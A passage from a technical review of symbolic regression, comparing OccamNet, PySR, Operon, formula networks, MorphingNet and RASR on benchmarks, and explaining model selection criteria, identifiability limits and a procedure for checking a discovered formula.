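These scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now, because they come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, all far weaker than the language models of late 2026. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, still calls the task "far from solved", but it relies on this 2025 benchmark. The problems have been public since April 2025, so models trained after that may have seen the answers. A law that nobody had written down before the model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

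Recall of known formulas makes discovery harder to measure, but it can help a scientist learn that a known law fits new measurements. The scientist should then treat the formula as a known hypothesis that passed a test, not as one derived independently from the data.

### Comparison with the layered design

| | OccamNet | Deep symbolic regression | Pre-trained transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
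| Learning | Anew for each dataset | Anew for each dataset | Once, on synthetic datasets | Once, mostly on text |
| Effect of new data | Through scores | Through scores | Network reads the data | Through scored examples in the prompt |
| New primitive | Add it to the list | Add it to the list | Usually train again | Ask for it in the prompt |
| Prior knowledge | Primitives, layers and penalties | Primitives and rules | Choice of training formulas | Description in words |
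| Work per dataset | Seconds to minutes in the tests above | Up to two million formulas | Seconds to minutes | About 1,000 model calls in LLM-SRBench |

Being able to change the primitives matters most when a problem needs an unusual function. A user who suspects that the Lambert W function belongs in a friction formula can add it to OccamNet or deep symbolic regression and start a new run. NeSymReS has no symbol for Lambert W, and it can't express x⁶ or x^y either. A language model can call any function its programming language provides, and it can also use loops and conditions.

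Pre-training saves the most time when someone has many similar datasets, because the model is trained once for all of them. It also sets fixed limits on how much data the model can use. RASR, for instance, uses at most 2,048 rows and 11 input variables, and Otte and colleagues report that this hurt its accuracy on four of 12 real-world datasets. OccamNet and deep symbolic regression are not pre-trained, so they don't have these limits, but they have to discover even common patterns, such as a product divided by a square, from scratch.

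Biggio and colleagues point out that users can control which formulas a pre-trained model is more likely to generate by choosing its training formulas. For example, an engineer could train one entirely on polynomials. In practice, only people with the resources to train a model have this control, while a user of OccamNet can change a layer or a penalty between runs. A description in words is even easier to change, but nobody can say exactly how it alters the probabilities of different formulas.

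The methods also work together. *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data (2023)* describes a hybrid in which a network like the one in deep symbolic regression generates the starting population for genetic programming. A later system, uDSR, combines five search strategies.

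## Choosing a method: alternatives and benchmark results

Two other families of methods can be used instead of samplers. Modern genetic programming evolves formulas without a neural network. Formula networks, whose units are functions such as sin and ×, use ordinary gradient training instead of a search.

### Modern genetic programming

PySR is a widely used open-source program for genetic programming. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how it works. By default it keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each and repeats these steps in every population:

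1. Draw 12 formulas at random. Pick the best one with 90% probability. Otherwise set it aside and give the next best the same chance.
2. Copy the chosen formula and change the copy at random, for instance by swapping an operator, inserting an operation or rescaling a constant. About one time in a hundred, swap branches between two chosen formulas instead.
3. Put the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population.

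The running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), equals x·(x + 1)/(x + 2). If a population already contains x·x/(x + 2), one lucky insertion can produce this formula by changing an x in the numerator to x + 1.

Replacing the oldest formula instead of the worst keeps an early successful formula from taking over the population. PySR also accepts more changes that make a formula worse at the start of each round than later on. With the default settings, a change that raises the error by 0.05 without changing the formula's size is accepted about 61% of the time at the start of a round and less than 1% of the time when the round is nine-tenths over.

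After 300,000 changes, PySR simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with a gradient method. It doesn't simplify after every change because some useful formulas are only reachable through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. To keep the search from concentrating on one size, PySR multiplies each formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same size. At the end it returns the best formula of each size.

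Users can add any function that takes one or two numbers and returns one, including functions with jumps. Cranmer's example is a power law whose exponent changes at x = 5. It uses a function cond(a, b) that returns 0 if a is negative and b otherwise. The formula x^(cond(x − 5, 3.4) − 2.1) then equals x^1.3 from 5 upwards and x^−2.1 below. (Cranmer prints the lower exponent as 4.5, but the definition gives −2.1.)

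Operon, another leading system, puts more effort into fitting constants. It adds free constants to every tree before scoring it and fits them all by nonlinear least squares (*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, 2024). A candidate such as x₁·sin(x₂) becomes something like w₁x₁·sin(w₂x₂), with the weights fitted to the data. This makes the search much less likely to discard a good structure because of one bad constant.

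Operon is also fast. According to *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022), it creates new formulas in parallel and evaluates them on fixed-size batches of data. It stores each formula tree as a list with the inputs before their operator, so x² + x becomes x x × x +. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* notes that this keeps each branch in one unbroken stretch of the list, which makes branches easy to swap. However, in Cranmer's 2023 comparison, Operon accepted neither user-defined nor discontinuous operators.

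### Formula networks

Most formula networks are modeled on the equation learner (EQL), which Martius and Lampert introduced in 2016. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero, but ordinary gradient steps leave many of them small instead of exactly zero. The program therefore deletes the small weights, retrains the rest and writes out the formula.

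EQL's user has to choose the unit functions in advance, as with OccamNet. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns its functions instead, one curve for each connection. Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces. More pieces make the curve more flexible but also add constants, and the full formula can contain hundreds of them. To shorten the formula, the software replaces each curve with the closest match from a list of familiar functions. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues on eight noise-free problems, this replacement tripled KAN's median error.

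Gao and colleagues' own network, MorphingNet, also learns its functions but builds them from formulas with only a few constants. One version uses the rational unit P(z)/(1 + Q(z)²), where P and Q are polynomials and z is a weighted sum of earlier values. The denominator is always at least 1, so the unit never divides by zero. For the same reason, a network of these units can't reproduce the running example near x = −2.

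The other version uses the unit

J(z) = (e^(qL) − 1)/q, with L = log(1 + βz)/β and q = α + iω.

As β approaches zero, L becomes z. The three trainable numbers α, ω and β then move the unit between familiar functions:

- β = 0 and ω = 0 give an exponential.
- β = 0 and α = 0 give sines and cosines.
- β = 0 with α and ω both nonzero gives a growing or fading wave.
- A nonzero β gives powers of 1 + βz, or a logarithm as q approaches zero.

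A search would have to jump from one of these functions to another, while gradient training can move between them through small changes in α, ω and β.

Suppose the data come from y = 2·sin(x₁)·x₂ + 1. MorphingNet handles them as follows:

1. It trains for 200 steps without a penalty, so that it doesn't remove a unit before the data have shown whether the unit is useful.
2. It adds the penalties. One of them acts on all the outgoing weights of a unit together. When they reach zero, nothing uses the unit any more and the program deletes it. A two-layer network starts with six units in each layer, and this formula needs only one.
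3. It prunes the network at 31 levels of strictness and retrains each version. A mild level might keep a small, useless weight on x₂ inside the sine, and a stricter one removes it.
4. Among the versions with nearly the lowest error on separate data, it takes the shortest.
5. It rewrites that formula with familiar functions, refits the constants and keeps each change only if the error stays within a fixed limit.

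The last step matters because the raw formula can be very long. A rational unit can only approximate a sine, using a ratio of polynomials. Several units may also together compute one part of the formula, with errors that cancel. In one test with a million rows and 50 inputs, the trained formula had 48 operations and 519 constants. Rewriting reduced it to 0.796·e^(z₂)·sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of three inputs each.

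In 34 cases, the true formula contained two functions missing from the list of familiar ones, and the program recovered none of these formulas. Its approximations were still accurate, with errors below one part in a million, compared with around one in 10,000 for Operon. In such cases, the user gets an excellent fit and a plot of each learned curve, but not the true formula.

### OccamNet's own tests

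Dugan and colleagues compared OccamNet with four other programs on six smooth functions. Besides Eureqa and deep symbolic regression, they ran AI Feynman, which tries to break a problem into simpler ones before searching, and Eplex, a genetic programming method. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Function | OccamNet | Deep symbolic regression | AI Feynman | Eureqa | Eplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
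| 2x² + 3x | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| sin(3x + 2) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| sin(x) + sin(2x) + sin(3x) | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (x² + x)/(x + 2) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| x₀²(x₀ + 1)/x₁⁵ | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| x₀²/2 + (x₁ + 1)²/2 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Mean success | 72% | 83% | 83% | 73% | 58% |

OccamNet's average is below that of deep symbolic regression and AI Feynman, but it is the only program that found every function at least once. This is useful in practice because a user can repeat a run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, ten runs will find the formula at least once 97% of the time. Still, each rival scored zero on exactly one function, so a different choice of six functions could have changed the result. Ten runs is also a small sample. OccamNet found sin(3x + 2) in eight of ten runs here, but in all ten in the separate tests of its settings described earlier.

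OccamNet did better on functions with conditions, sorting or repeated rules. Its mean success rate on eight such problems was 84%, compared with 71% for Eureqa and 44% for Eplex. Only OccamNet found the rule from the training section that squares or halves a number four times. Eplex never found any of the three simplest conditional functions, such as 3x for positive x and x otherwise. Dugan and colleagues suspect that it needed longer equivalents of these formulas, which their depth limit ruled out, so its score partly reflects the test conditions.

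On five equations with no output variable, OccamNet succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and Eureqa in 36. Most of the gap comes from conservation of momentum, m₁v₁ − m₂v₂ = 0, which OccamNet found in every run and Eureqa in none. Dugan and colleagues left the other programs out of this test because they don't penalize trivial answers.

Results on the 15 real-world datasets are more mixed. When OccamNet and Eplex each tried a million formulas on an ordinary processor, OccamNet was usually faster, often by a factor of ten, but Eplex had lower training and test errors overall. With a graphics processor and many more formulas, OccamNet had the lower test error on 10 of the 15 datasets and ran more than nine times as fast on average. If the two methods were equally good, OccamNet would still win on at least 10 of the 15 datasets about 15% of the time by chance.

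The paper's introduction overstates these results. It says OccamNet "consistently outperforms other symbolic regression algorithms" on real-world data and consistently reaches the state of the art across many tasks. The tables support only the claim that OccamNet is fast, handles unusual kinds of formula well and is competitive on the rest. The abstract is more careful and says only that OccamNet "can outperform" other methods.

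### OccamNet on social-science data

Balla and colleagues applied OccamNet to several datasets besides the production, predator-prey and measles data described earlier, including one of citations among physics preprints from 1993 to 2003. In OccamNet's formula, the number of citations grows as the number of papers to the power 1.692, close to the exponent from an earlier study. When the number of papers doubles, total citations therefore rise about 3.2-fold, and citations per paper rise by about 60%.

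OccamNet also fitted the distribution of links per item in this citation network and in Wikipedia. With the same penalty on formula size, it chose a simple power law for Wikipedia and a more complex formula for the citations. This result is more interesting than the growth law because the user did not have to decide beforehand that the two networks needed different forms.

For economic growth, Balla and colleagues first generated artificial data from the Solow–Swan model, a standard account of how capital accumulates, and OccamNet recovered its equation. They then used data from 18 OECD countries to compare growth models of different sizes, fitting all the countries together as they had done with the measles cycles. In most of these case studies, OccamNet recovered forms that researchers already knew. The studies show that it can work with small, noisy datasets, but they don't test whether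 it would lead social scientists to a correct law that nobody had proposed.

### SRBench 2.0

Developers who test their own method can choose the problems. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) instead ran 25 methods on 24 datasets, 30 times each. In this benchmark, SRBench 2.0, every run gets one processor core, up to six hours to tune the settings and one hour to train. Some methods also use a graphics processor. The benchmark doesn't include OccamNet, and the most similar method it does include is QLattice, a closed-source program that also samples formulas from a learned distribution.

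Half of the datasets form the black-box track, which has no known formulas and measures prediction on held-out data. Aldeia and colleagues left out datasets that were easy for every method or for a straight-line model. No method was best on all 12, and some that did poorly overall did best on a particular dataset. Most of the strongest methods fit their constants with a separate optimizer, which is a concern for OccamNet users because OccamNet fits constants slowly.

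The other half have an accepted law or a standard empirical formula, with real measurements or artificial noise and between 6 and 236 rows. Among the formulas closest to the accepted ones, Aldeia and colleagues count only one recovered law, the relation between the brightness and the period of certain stars. For Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance a to its orbital period, the closest formula was

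1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

in rescaled units. It fits the data for six planets almost perfectly. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted period levels off at 2.76, and all very distant planets would take about the same time to orbit the Sun.

### RASR and MorphingNet in October 2026

Otte and colleagues tested RASR, the pre-trained transformer from the previous section, on the black-box track of SRBench 2.0. Among 28 methods, it had the best average rank for R², the share of variation in the output that a formula explains. Its error would have had to fall by 7.4% on average to match the best method on each dataset. Its formulas averaged 27 symbols. EQL ranked close behind, but its formulas were about five times as long. Two RASR variants trained with stronger penalties on formula size averaged 18 and 10 symbols but fit the data less well.

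This ranking has several limitations. It covers only 12 datasets, and RASR used a graphics processor while most of its rivals used a single core. On a crime dataset with 47 rows, PySR failed in all 30 runs and Operon in 26, and Otte and colleagues counted each failed run as an R² of zero. With 28 methods and 12 datasets, failing on one dataset can worsen a method's average rank by up to 2.25 places. RASR was also at a disadvantage on the four datasets that exceeded its size limits. On the other eight, its average gap to the best method was about 4%, compared with almost 10% for the next method.

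Scores also depend on how runs are combined. SRBench 2.0 scores each method by its best results over 30 runs, which favours erratic methods. RASR leads with 0.75, and six methods, including EQL and Eplex, tie for second with 0.74. If the median run is used instead, RASR still leads, by 0.68 to 0.66.

Gao and colleagues tested MorphingNet on the known formulas in the original SRBench from 2021. It has 116 problems from the Feynman lectures and 14 differential equations from a collection named after the mathematician Steven Strogatz. A method solves a problem if its formula has an R² above 0.999. The table gives the percentage solved at each level of added noise:

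| Method | No noise | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 70.1 |
| MorphingNet, exponential units | 95.3 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| Operon | 85 | 86 | 85 | 68 |
| MRGP (genetic programming) | 88 | 87 | 83 | 3 |
| GP-GOMEA (genetic programming) | 71 | 72 | 72 | 67 |
| AI Feynman | 74 | 73 | 69 | 12 |

MorphingNet leads clearly when there is little noise. At 10% noise, its lead over Operon is about two points, which is within the variation between repeated tests. These scores are for the raw formulas, before any rewriting. Without noise, the typical rational formula predicts very well, but it has 59 operations and 216 constants, so it would be hard to read.

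Speed is the other strong result. On artificial datasets with a million rows, MorphingNet took 4.5 minutes on three graphics processors, while Operon took 11.8 hours with four processor threads. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. When both ran on ordinary processors, MorphingNet was no faster at a thousand rows and about 11 times as fast at a million, though the million-row figure comes from only two datasets. Rewriting a formula usually takes another three or four minutes.

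### Why scores from different tracks don't combine

RASR has the best average rank on one track, and MorphingNet solves 97% of the problems on another. These results can't be compared directly because they measure different things. An average rank depends on which other methods took part and doesn't reflect how large the gaps between them are, while the percentage solved depends on the threshold and on how hard the problems are. The problems also differ, since every Feynman problem has a short formula and the black-box data may not follow one.

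Even an average within one benchmark can hide a large difference. Otte and colleagues also tested RASR on the Feynman and Strogatz problems, so the two methods can be set side by side there (percentage solved):

| Method | Feynman, no noise | Feynman, 10% noise | Strogatz, no noise | Strogatz, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphingNet, rational units | 97.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 | 17.1 |
| RASR | 78.9 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 65.0 |
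| Operon | 85.2 | about 76 | 86.4 | 5.0 |

(Operon's Feynman score with noise is calculated from its combined score of 68%.) At 10% noise, RASR solves about 72% of all 130 problems and MorphingNet 70%. These averages are close even though RASR is almost four times as successful on the Strogatz problems, because the Feynman problems outnumber those by eight to one. The comparison is also rough, because MorphingNet trained on up to 10,000 rows per problem and RASR on at most 2,048. RASR is weak on formulas with many variables. Without noise, it solved 87% of the Feynman problems with up to five variables but only 22% of those with six or more.

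None of these percentages measures recovery of the true formula. By the standard behind them, even the line x − 1 would solve the running example on data between x = 50 and x = 100, though it is the wrong formula. In the SymbolicArena benchmark, Zhang and colleagues scored fit and closeness to the true formula separately. The tree-search method iMCTS had the best fit score, 78 out of 100, but scored only 42 for closeness. FePySR had the best closeness score, 48.

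Rankings can also reverse between benchmarks. In SymbolicArena, PySR scored 70 for fit and the Python version of Operon scored 39. On Gao and colleagues' eight noise-free problems, PySR's median error was about 25 times as large as Operon's. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues mostly used default settings, which may suit some programs better than others. OccamNet does not appear in either comparison or in the RASR and MorphingNet tests, so there is little evidence on how it compares with today's best genetic programming.

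### Matching a method to a problem

For most users the properties of their own problem are a better guide than an overall ranking. These are reasonable first choices, and trying a second method is usually worth the time:

| Situation | Try first | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few data points | RASR, or OccamNet if several small datasets should follow one law | RASR offered some of the best trade-offs between size and fit on 10 of 12 problems with 6 to 236 rows. OccamNet can fit one form to all the datasets together. | RASR has a fixed set of operators and accepts at most 11 inputs. OccamNet fits constants slowly. |
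| A million rows | MorphingNet on a graphics processor | It took minutes where Operon took hours. | The raw formula is long, and rewriting may not find the true one. |
| Rules with jumps, conditions or loops | OccamNet or PySR | Both accept operations without derivatives, and OccamNet can also repeat a rule. | OccamNet can't fit a threshold by gradient descent. PySR can change one by mutation. |
| Unknown function shapes | MorphingNet | It learns the shape of each function before looking for a name. | It recovers the exact formula only if its list contains the right functions. |
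| A very short formula | PySR with a size limit, or RASR's shortest variant | PySR came second of 15 for brevity in SymbolicArena. RASR's shortest variant averaged 10 symbols. | A short formula may leave out real effects. |

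## Picking one formula and testing whether it is the right one

A search usually returns many candidate formulas. Most programs discard a formula if another is both smaller and more accurate. The remaining formulas form the Pareto front, which often includes one for almost every size, so the user still has to choose.

### How selection criteria disagree

Suppose we have 600 data points from the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), which equals x − 1 + 2/(x + 2). The x values are spread evenly from 20 to 30, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table compares four forms with fitted constants a, b, c and d. The true form is x + a + b/(x + 2), with a = −1 and b = 2. Misfit is the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. Lower is better in the last three columns.

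| Form | Size | Fitted constants | Misfit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + a | 3 | 1 | 602.96 | 604.96 | 609.36 |
| ax + b | 5 | 2 | 598.04 | 602.04 | 610.83 |
| x + a + b/(x + 2) | 9 | 2 | 598.00 | 602.00 | 610.79 |
| ax³ + bx² + cx + d | 13 | 4 | 596.00 | 604.00 | 621.59 |

All four forms are on the Pareto front, and each of them wins by some common rule.

Training error favours the cubic, because every extra constant lets a formula follow the noise a little more closely.

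Many users look for the "elbow" of the front, the point after which extra size adds little accuracy. Here the elbow is ax + b. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, object that this rule rests on arbitrary choices of how to measure error, how to measure size, and what counts as an elbow. A fixed penalty per unit of size is just as arbitrary, since the user has to pick its weight. Cranmer also calls the choice of selection criterion "somewhat arbitrary" and reviews the whole front when he compares programs.

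The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to the misfit for each fitted constant. It estimates how well a formula will predict new data from the same source. Held-out error measures this directly, on data the search did not use. The true form has the lowest AIC here, but only by 0.04, which is well within chance variation. Held-out error would not help either, because on new points between 20 and 30 the expected squared errors of the four forms differ by less than half a percent, too little for a few hundred test points to detect reliably.

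The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to pick the formula most likely to have generated the data. It adds a penalty of log n for each constant, where n is the number of data points. With 600 points, the penalty per constant is 6.4 instead of 2, so x + a scores better under BIC.

AIC and BIC penalize a formula for its fitted constants but not for its operations, so even a very long formula gets no penalty if the search builds its constants out of 1s, as OccamNet often does. Description length also takes the operations into account. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) explains it as the amount of information needed to send someone the data by sending a formula and then the errors it leaves. A longer formula takes more information to send, as does each extra digit of a constant, but both can reduce the information needed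 for the errors. The best formula has the lowest total. Under the version that Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) use in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, the description length of x + a is more than 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) shorter than that of the true form.

A Bayesian score gives each form a probability of being the true one, given the data:

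p(form | data) ∝ p(form) × (average of p(data | form, constants) over the possible constants).

Averaging over all settings of the constants penalizes forms with many constants, because such a form may fit very well at one setting but fits badly at most others. Under mild assumptions, the negative logarithm of a form's probability given the data is BIC/2 − log p(form), plus a number that is the same for every form. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that this quantity is also a description length, so the most probable form is the one that compresses the data best. The user still has to supply p(form), the plausibility of each form before seeing the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base theirs on how often each operation appears in a collection of published formulas, and defend the choice as arbitrary but open to inspection.

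### How well the criteria work

Soltani and colleagues tested the criteria on seven known functions, each with 100 noisy data points. For each function, they randomly altered the true formula until they had 100 rivals that fitted the training data better than the original did. They then ranked the candidates by each criterion and recorded the true formula's rank.

| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula | Best rank on any function |
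|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 2 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 |
| AIC with a small-sample correction | 7.4 | 4 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 |
| Bootstrap estimate of prediction error | 31.7 | 7 |
| Training error | 61.7 | 21 |

A penalty clearly helps. But no criterion ranked the true formula first on any of the seven functions, so a user who kept only the top formula would have been wrong every time. The test was hard because every rival was closely related to the true formula and fit the data better, though it was made easier by the fact that most of the criteria were given the true noise level. Soltani and colleagues also cite a study by Ramlan and colleagues on 20 real datasets, where no criterion was reliable. Criteria that stressed accuracy often overfitted, while those that stressed simplicity underfitted.

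Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their own Bayesian program with PySR on data from the line 4.1x − 2.3. Both found the line when there was little noise. With heavy noise, PySR overfitted badly. The Bayesian program sometimes returned a formula that was too simple, but its error in those cases was small compared with the noise. PySR ran with default settings, so the comparison tests its default method of choosing a formula more than its search.

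*Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that the theory behind BIC and description length applies most naturally when the true formula is among the candidates. If the search lacks a primitive that the true formula needs, these criteria can only rank wrong formulas against each other.

### Testing for recovery by computer algebra

On benchmark problems the true formula f is known, so a program can check whether a candidate g matches it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe SRBench's rule, which counts g as a recovery if the computer algebra package SymPy can reduce f − g or g/f to a constant.

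This test accepts a formula that is off by a constant, so x − 0.925 would count as a recovery of x − 1. But it rejects (x² + x)/(x + 2.0001) for a tiny error in one constant, unless someone rounds the constants first. SymPy may also fail to show that two equivalent expressions are equal. Aldeia and colleagues call its simplification unreliable and note that it can even make a formula longer. Better software can only partly solve this, because Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide equality for all formulas built from sines, exponentials and absolute values. Comparing values at many points, inside and outside the range of the data, is a useful second check.

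A pass-or-fail test also hides near misses. For the electric potential of a dipole, p·cos θ/(4πε₀r²), Kahlmeyer and colleagues' program returned p·cos θ/(10.44·ε₀^1.5·r²). This formula depends correctly on p, θ and r but has the wrong power of ε₀, and SRBench scores it as a failure. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore also measure the share of subexpressions that two formulas have in common, which is 0.47 here.

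With real measurements there is no known formula to compare against, and a high fit is a poor substitute. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. For the density of a moving electric charge, the program selected ρ₀/cos(v/c) instead of the correct ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds both are close to ρ₀(1 + v²/(2c²)), but as v approaches c, the true density grows without limit while the selected formula approaches only 1.85ρ₀. For the average energy of a quantum oscillator, the program returned the classical law, k_B·T (Boltzmann's constant times temperature), which had an R² of 0.99 on test data even though it leaves out the quantum physics.

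A true law can also fit the data only moderately well. Aldeia and colleagues note that the accepted laws don't reach a perfect R² on some historical data, including Hubble's measurements of galaxies, because the data are noisy. A more complex formula with a higher R² on such data is often fitting the noise.

### When the data cannot separate two formulas

The 600 points in the table were not an arbitrary number. Between x = 20 and x = 30, the term 2/(x + 2) falls only from 0.091 to 0.063, with an average of 0.075. The best version of x + a is therefore x − 0.925. It differs from the truth by an amount d with a standard deviation of about 0.008, while the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The difference reaches two standard errors when d·√n/σ = 2, which gives

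n = (2σ/d)² ≈ 600.

Even then, a 95% confidence interval for b in the true form would typically run from about 0 to 4, so it would barely rule out the term being absent.

A competing formula with an adjustable slope is much harder to rule out. The difference between the line 0.997x − 0.855 and the true formula has a standard deviation of only 0.00078, so telling them apart would take about 65,000 data points.

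Measurements near x = 0 would rule out both lines. The true value there is 0, while the lines give −0.925 and −0.855, so each is off by more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise. One measurement would be enough in principle, but taking a few guards against a faulty one.

Biologists face the same problem when they model population growth. In *Enhancing generalizability of model discovery across parameter space with multi-experiment equation learning*, simulated populations that started closer to equilibrium showed a narrower range of the dynamics, so they gave less information about the equation. A population that started at equilibrium would reveal only the equilibrium value.

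Standard measures of uncertainty do not detect such rivals. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and Olivetti de Franca, 2026) surveys the available methods. Confidence intervals for constants assume that the formula has the right form. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out data. Whatever formula is used, these intervals are guaranteed to contain a chosen share of new observations, provided that the new data follow the same distribution as the old. Around the line x − 0.925, a 95% interval would be roughly ±0.2, which is correct for x between 20 and 30 but misses the true value at x = 0 by a wide margin.

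### How noise limits recovery

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) asked when it is possible to identify the true formula from noisy data. They generated 40 datasets at each noise level and sampled formulas with a Bayesian program. They called the true formula learnable from a dataset if no sampled formula had a shorter description length than it did.

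For one formula with 100 data points, the true formula always ranked first at low noise. From a noise level of about 0.6, other formulas ranked above it on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on almost all. At about 3, most of the sampled formulas suddenly became trivial, such as a constant. Predictions were close to the best possible at both low and high noise. At high noise the chosen formula was wrong, but its errors were small compared with the noise. Predictions were worst at intermediate noise, where the true formula could be learned only some of the time.

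They estimate the limit by asking when a constant becomes a shorter description of the data than the true formula. For large N this happens at a noise level of about

s = √(vN / (2Δ + (k − 1)·log N)),

where N is the number of points, v is the variance of the true function over the range of the data, k is its number of fitted constants, and Δ is how many more nats it takes to send the true form than a constant. The limit rises with N, so enough data can overcome any fixed amount of noise.

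This is an upper bound, because another rival may be preferred at a lower noise level. It was close to the real limit in their tests, but it is far too high in the running example. With 600 points between 20 and 30, k = 2 and Δ = 10, the formula gives a limit of about 14. That calculation uses a constant as the rival, but the serious rival here is x + a. Repeating it with x + a gives about 0.08, even if both forms are equally plausible in advance. The range of the data can therefore matter much more than the noise.

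Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues say that beyond the limit no method can learn the formula from the data alone. But a physicist who knows that y must be 0 at x = 0 could reject both lines without another measurement.

### Sets of equally good formulas

Statisticians call the set of models with error below some threshold a Rashomon set, after an observation by Leo Breiman. *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that noise makes these sets large and finite data make them inevitable. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues saw signs of a Rashomon set near their limit, where formulas other than the true one and a constant had the shortest descriptions.

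*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the set of good models is large if very different kinds of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, perform about equally well. It treats a large set as an opportunity, since the user can pick a model with other good properties. That is sensible for someone who wants a readable prediction rule, but someone looking for a law has to choose among the models on some basis other than the data.

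### What a sampler's probabilities mean

At the end of training, OccamNet may draw one formula 99% of the time. Training would push this frequency towards 100% even if another formula fitted the data almost as well, so 99% is not the probability that the formula is true.

Boussif and colleagues explain why a sampler trained on reward alone settles on one formula. Suppose that, given the data, formula A has a 75% probability of being true and formula B has 25%. Let the reward R be the logarithm of this probability, so that A's reward is higher than B's by log 3. A sampler that draws A with probability p and B otherwise has an average reward of p·R(A) + (1 − p)·R(B). This is highest at p = 1, so training leads the sampler to draw A every time.

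The result changes if training also rewards variety by adding the entropy −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) to the expected reward. The sum is highest when log(p/(1 − p)) = R(A) − R(B) = log 3, which gives p = 0.75. The sampler then draws each formula as often as the evidence supports, and statisticians call this distribution the posterior.

OccamNet's training has no bonus for variety, and its fitness is not a log-probability. Deep symbolic regression gives a small bonus for variety, but it learns only from its best samples, and its reward is not a log-probability either. Using BIC as the reward is not enough, as Boussif and colleagues point out about another system that does so with risk-seeking training.

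Their own system, ERRLESS, trains with the entropy term but only approximates the posterior. They tested it on seven small formulas with 20 noisy points each and averaged the predictions of the formulas it sampled. On five of the seven problems, this average predicted the test data less accurately than a constant would have. Another Bayesian method did even worse on this measure, although it found the better single formula on most problems. For now, even samplers designed to represent uncertainty need an independent check.

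### A procedure for checking a formula

These steps work with any search program:

1. **Repeat the search with new random seeds.** If the runs return different formulas with clearly different scores, the search is at fault. If the scores are nearly equal, the data may not be able to separate the formulas.
2. **Resample the data.** Draw as many rows as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, and search again. Do this many times. A formula that survives new seeds but changes with the sample depends on a few particular rows.
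3. **Compare terms, not whole formulas.** Put the results in a common form first, since equal formulas can look different. In the running example, nearly every run on data between 20 and 30 should contain a part close to x, while the term 2/(x + 2) would come and go.
4. **Find where the surviving rivals disagree.** Plot their differences over every range that is possible to measure, and compare them with the noise. For x − 0.925 and the truth, the difference is 0.09 at x = 10, where about five points would reach two standard errors. At x = 5 it is 0.21, and one point would do.
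5. **Measure there.** Write down each rival's prediction beforehand, and keep the new points out of the search until after the comparison.

If new measurements are impossible, the user can report all the surviving formulas and the range over which they agree. In theory, averaging the formulas' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, works better than picking one formula.

Even when all the runs produce the same formula, it can be wrong, because every run uses the same primitives and the true formula may need a function that is not among them. Only the new measurements in step 5 are likely to reveal the error.

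## Comparing a formula with a black-box model

A formula can pass these checks and still be the wrong choice, because a black-box model trained on the same data may predict better. The usual rivals are neural networks, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. A fair comparison gives every model the same rows and similar tuning, and covers five things:

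| What to compare | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error inside the training range | Hold out rows at random |
| Error outside it | Hold out every row beyond a chosen value of one input |
| Data needed | Train again on half and on a quarter of the rows |
| Cost | Time the training, including repeated runs, and the predictions |
| Sensitivity to noise | Add noise to the training outputs and test on clean ones |

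A random split can't test extrapolation, because both parts of the data cover the same range.

### Error inside the range

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, the output of such a network is a chain of straight line segments. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a segment of width h meets the true curve at both ends, its error is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative over that segment. For the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2), the second derivative between x = 0 and x = 4 is at most 0.5, so segments of width 0.5 can stay within 0.016 of the curve. For sin(3x + 2), the second derivative reaches 9, and segments of the same width can be off by 0.28.

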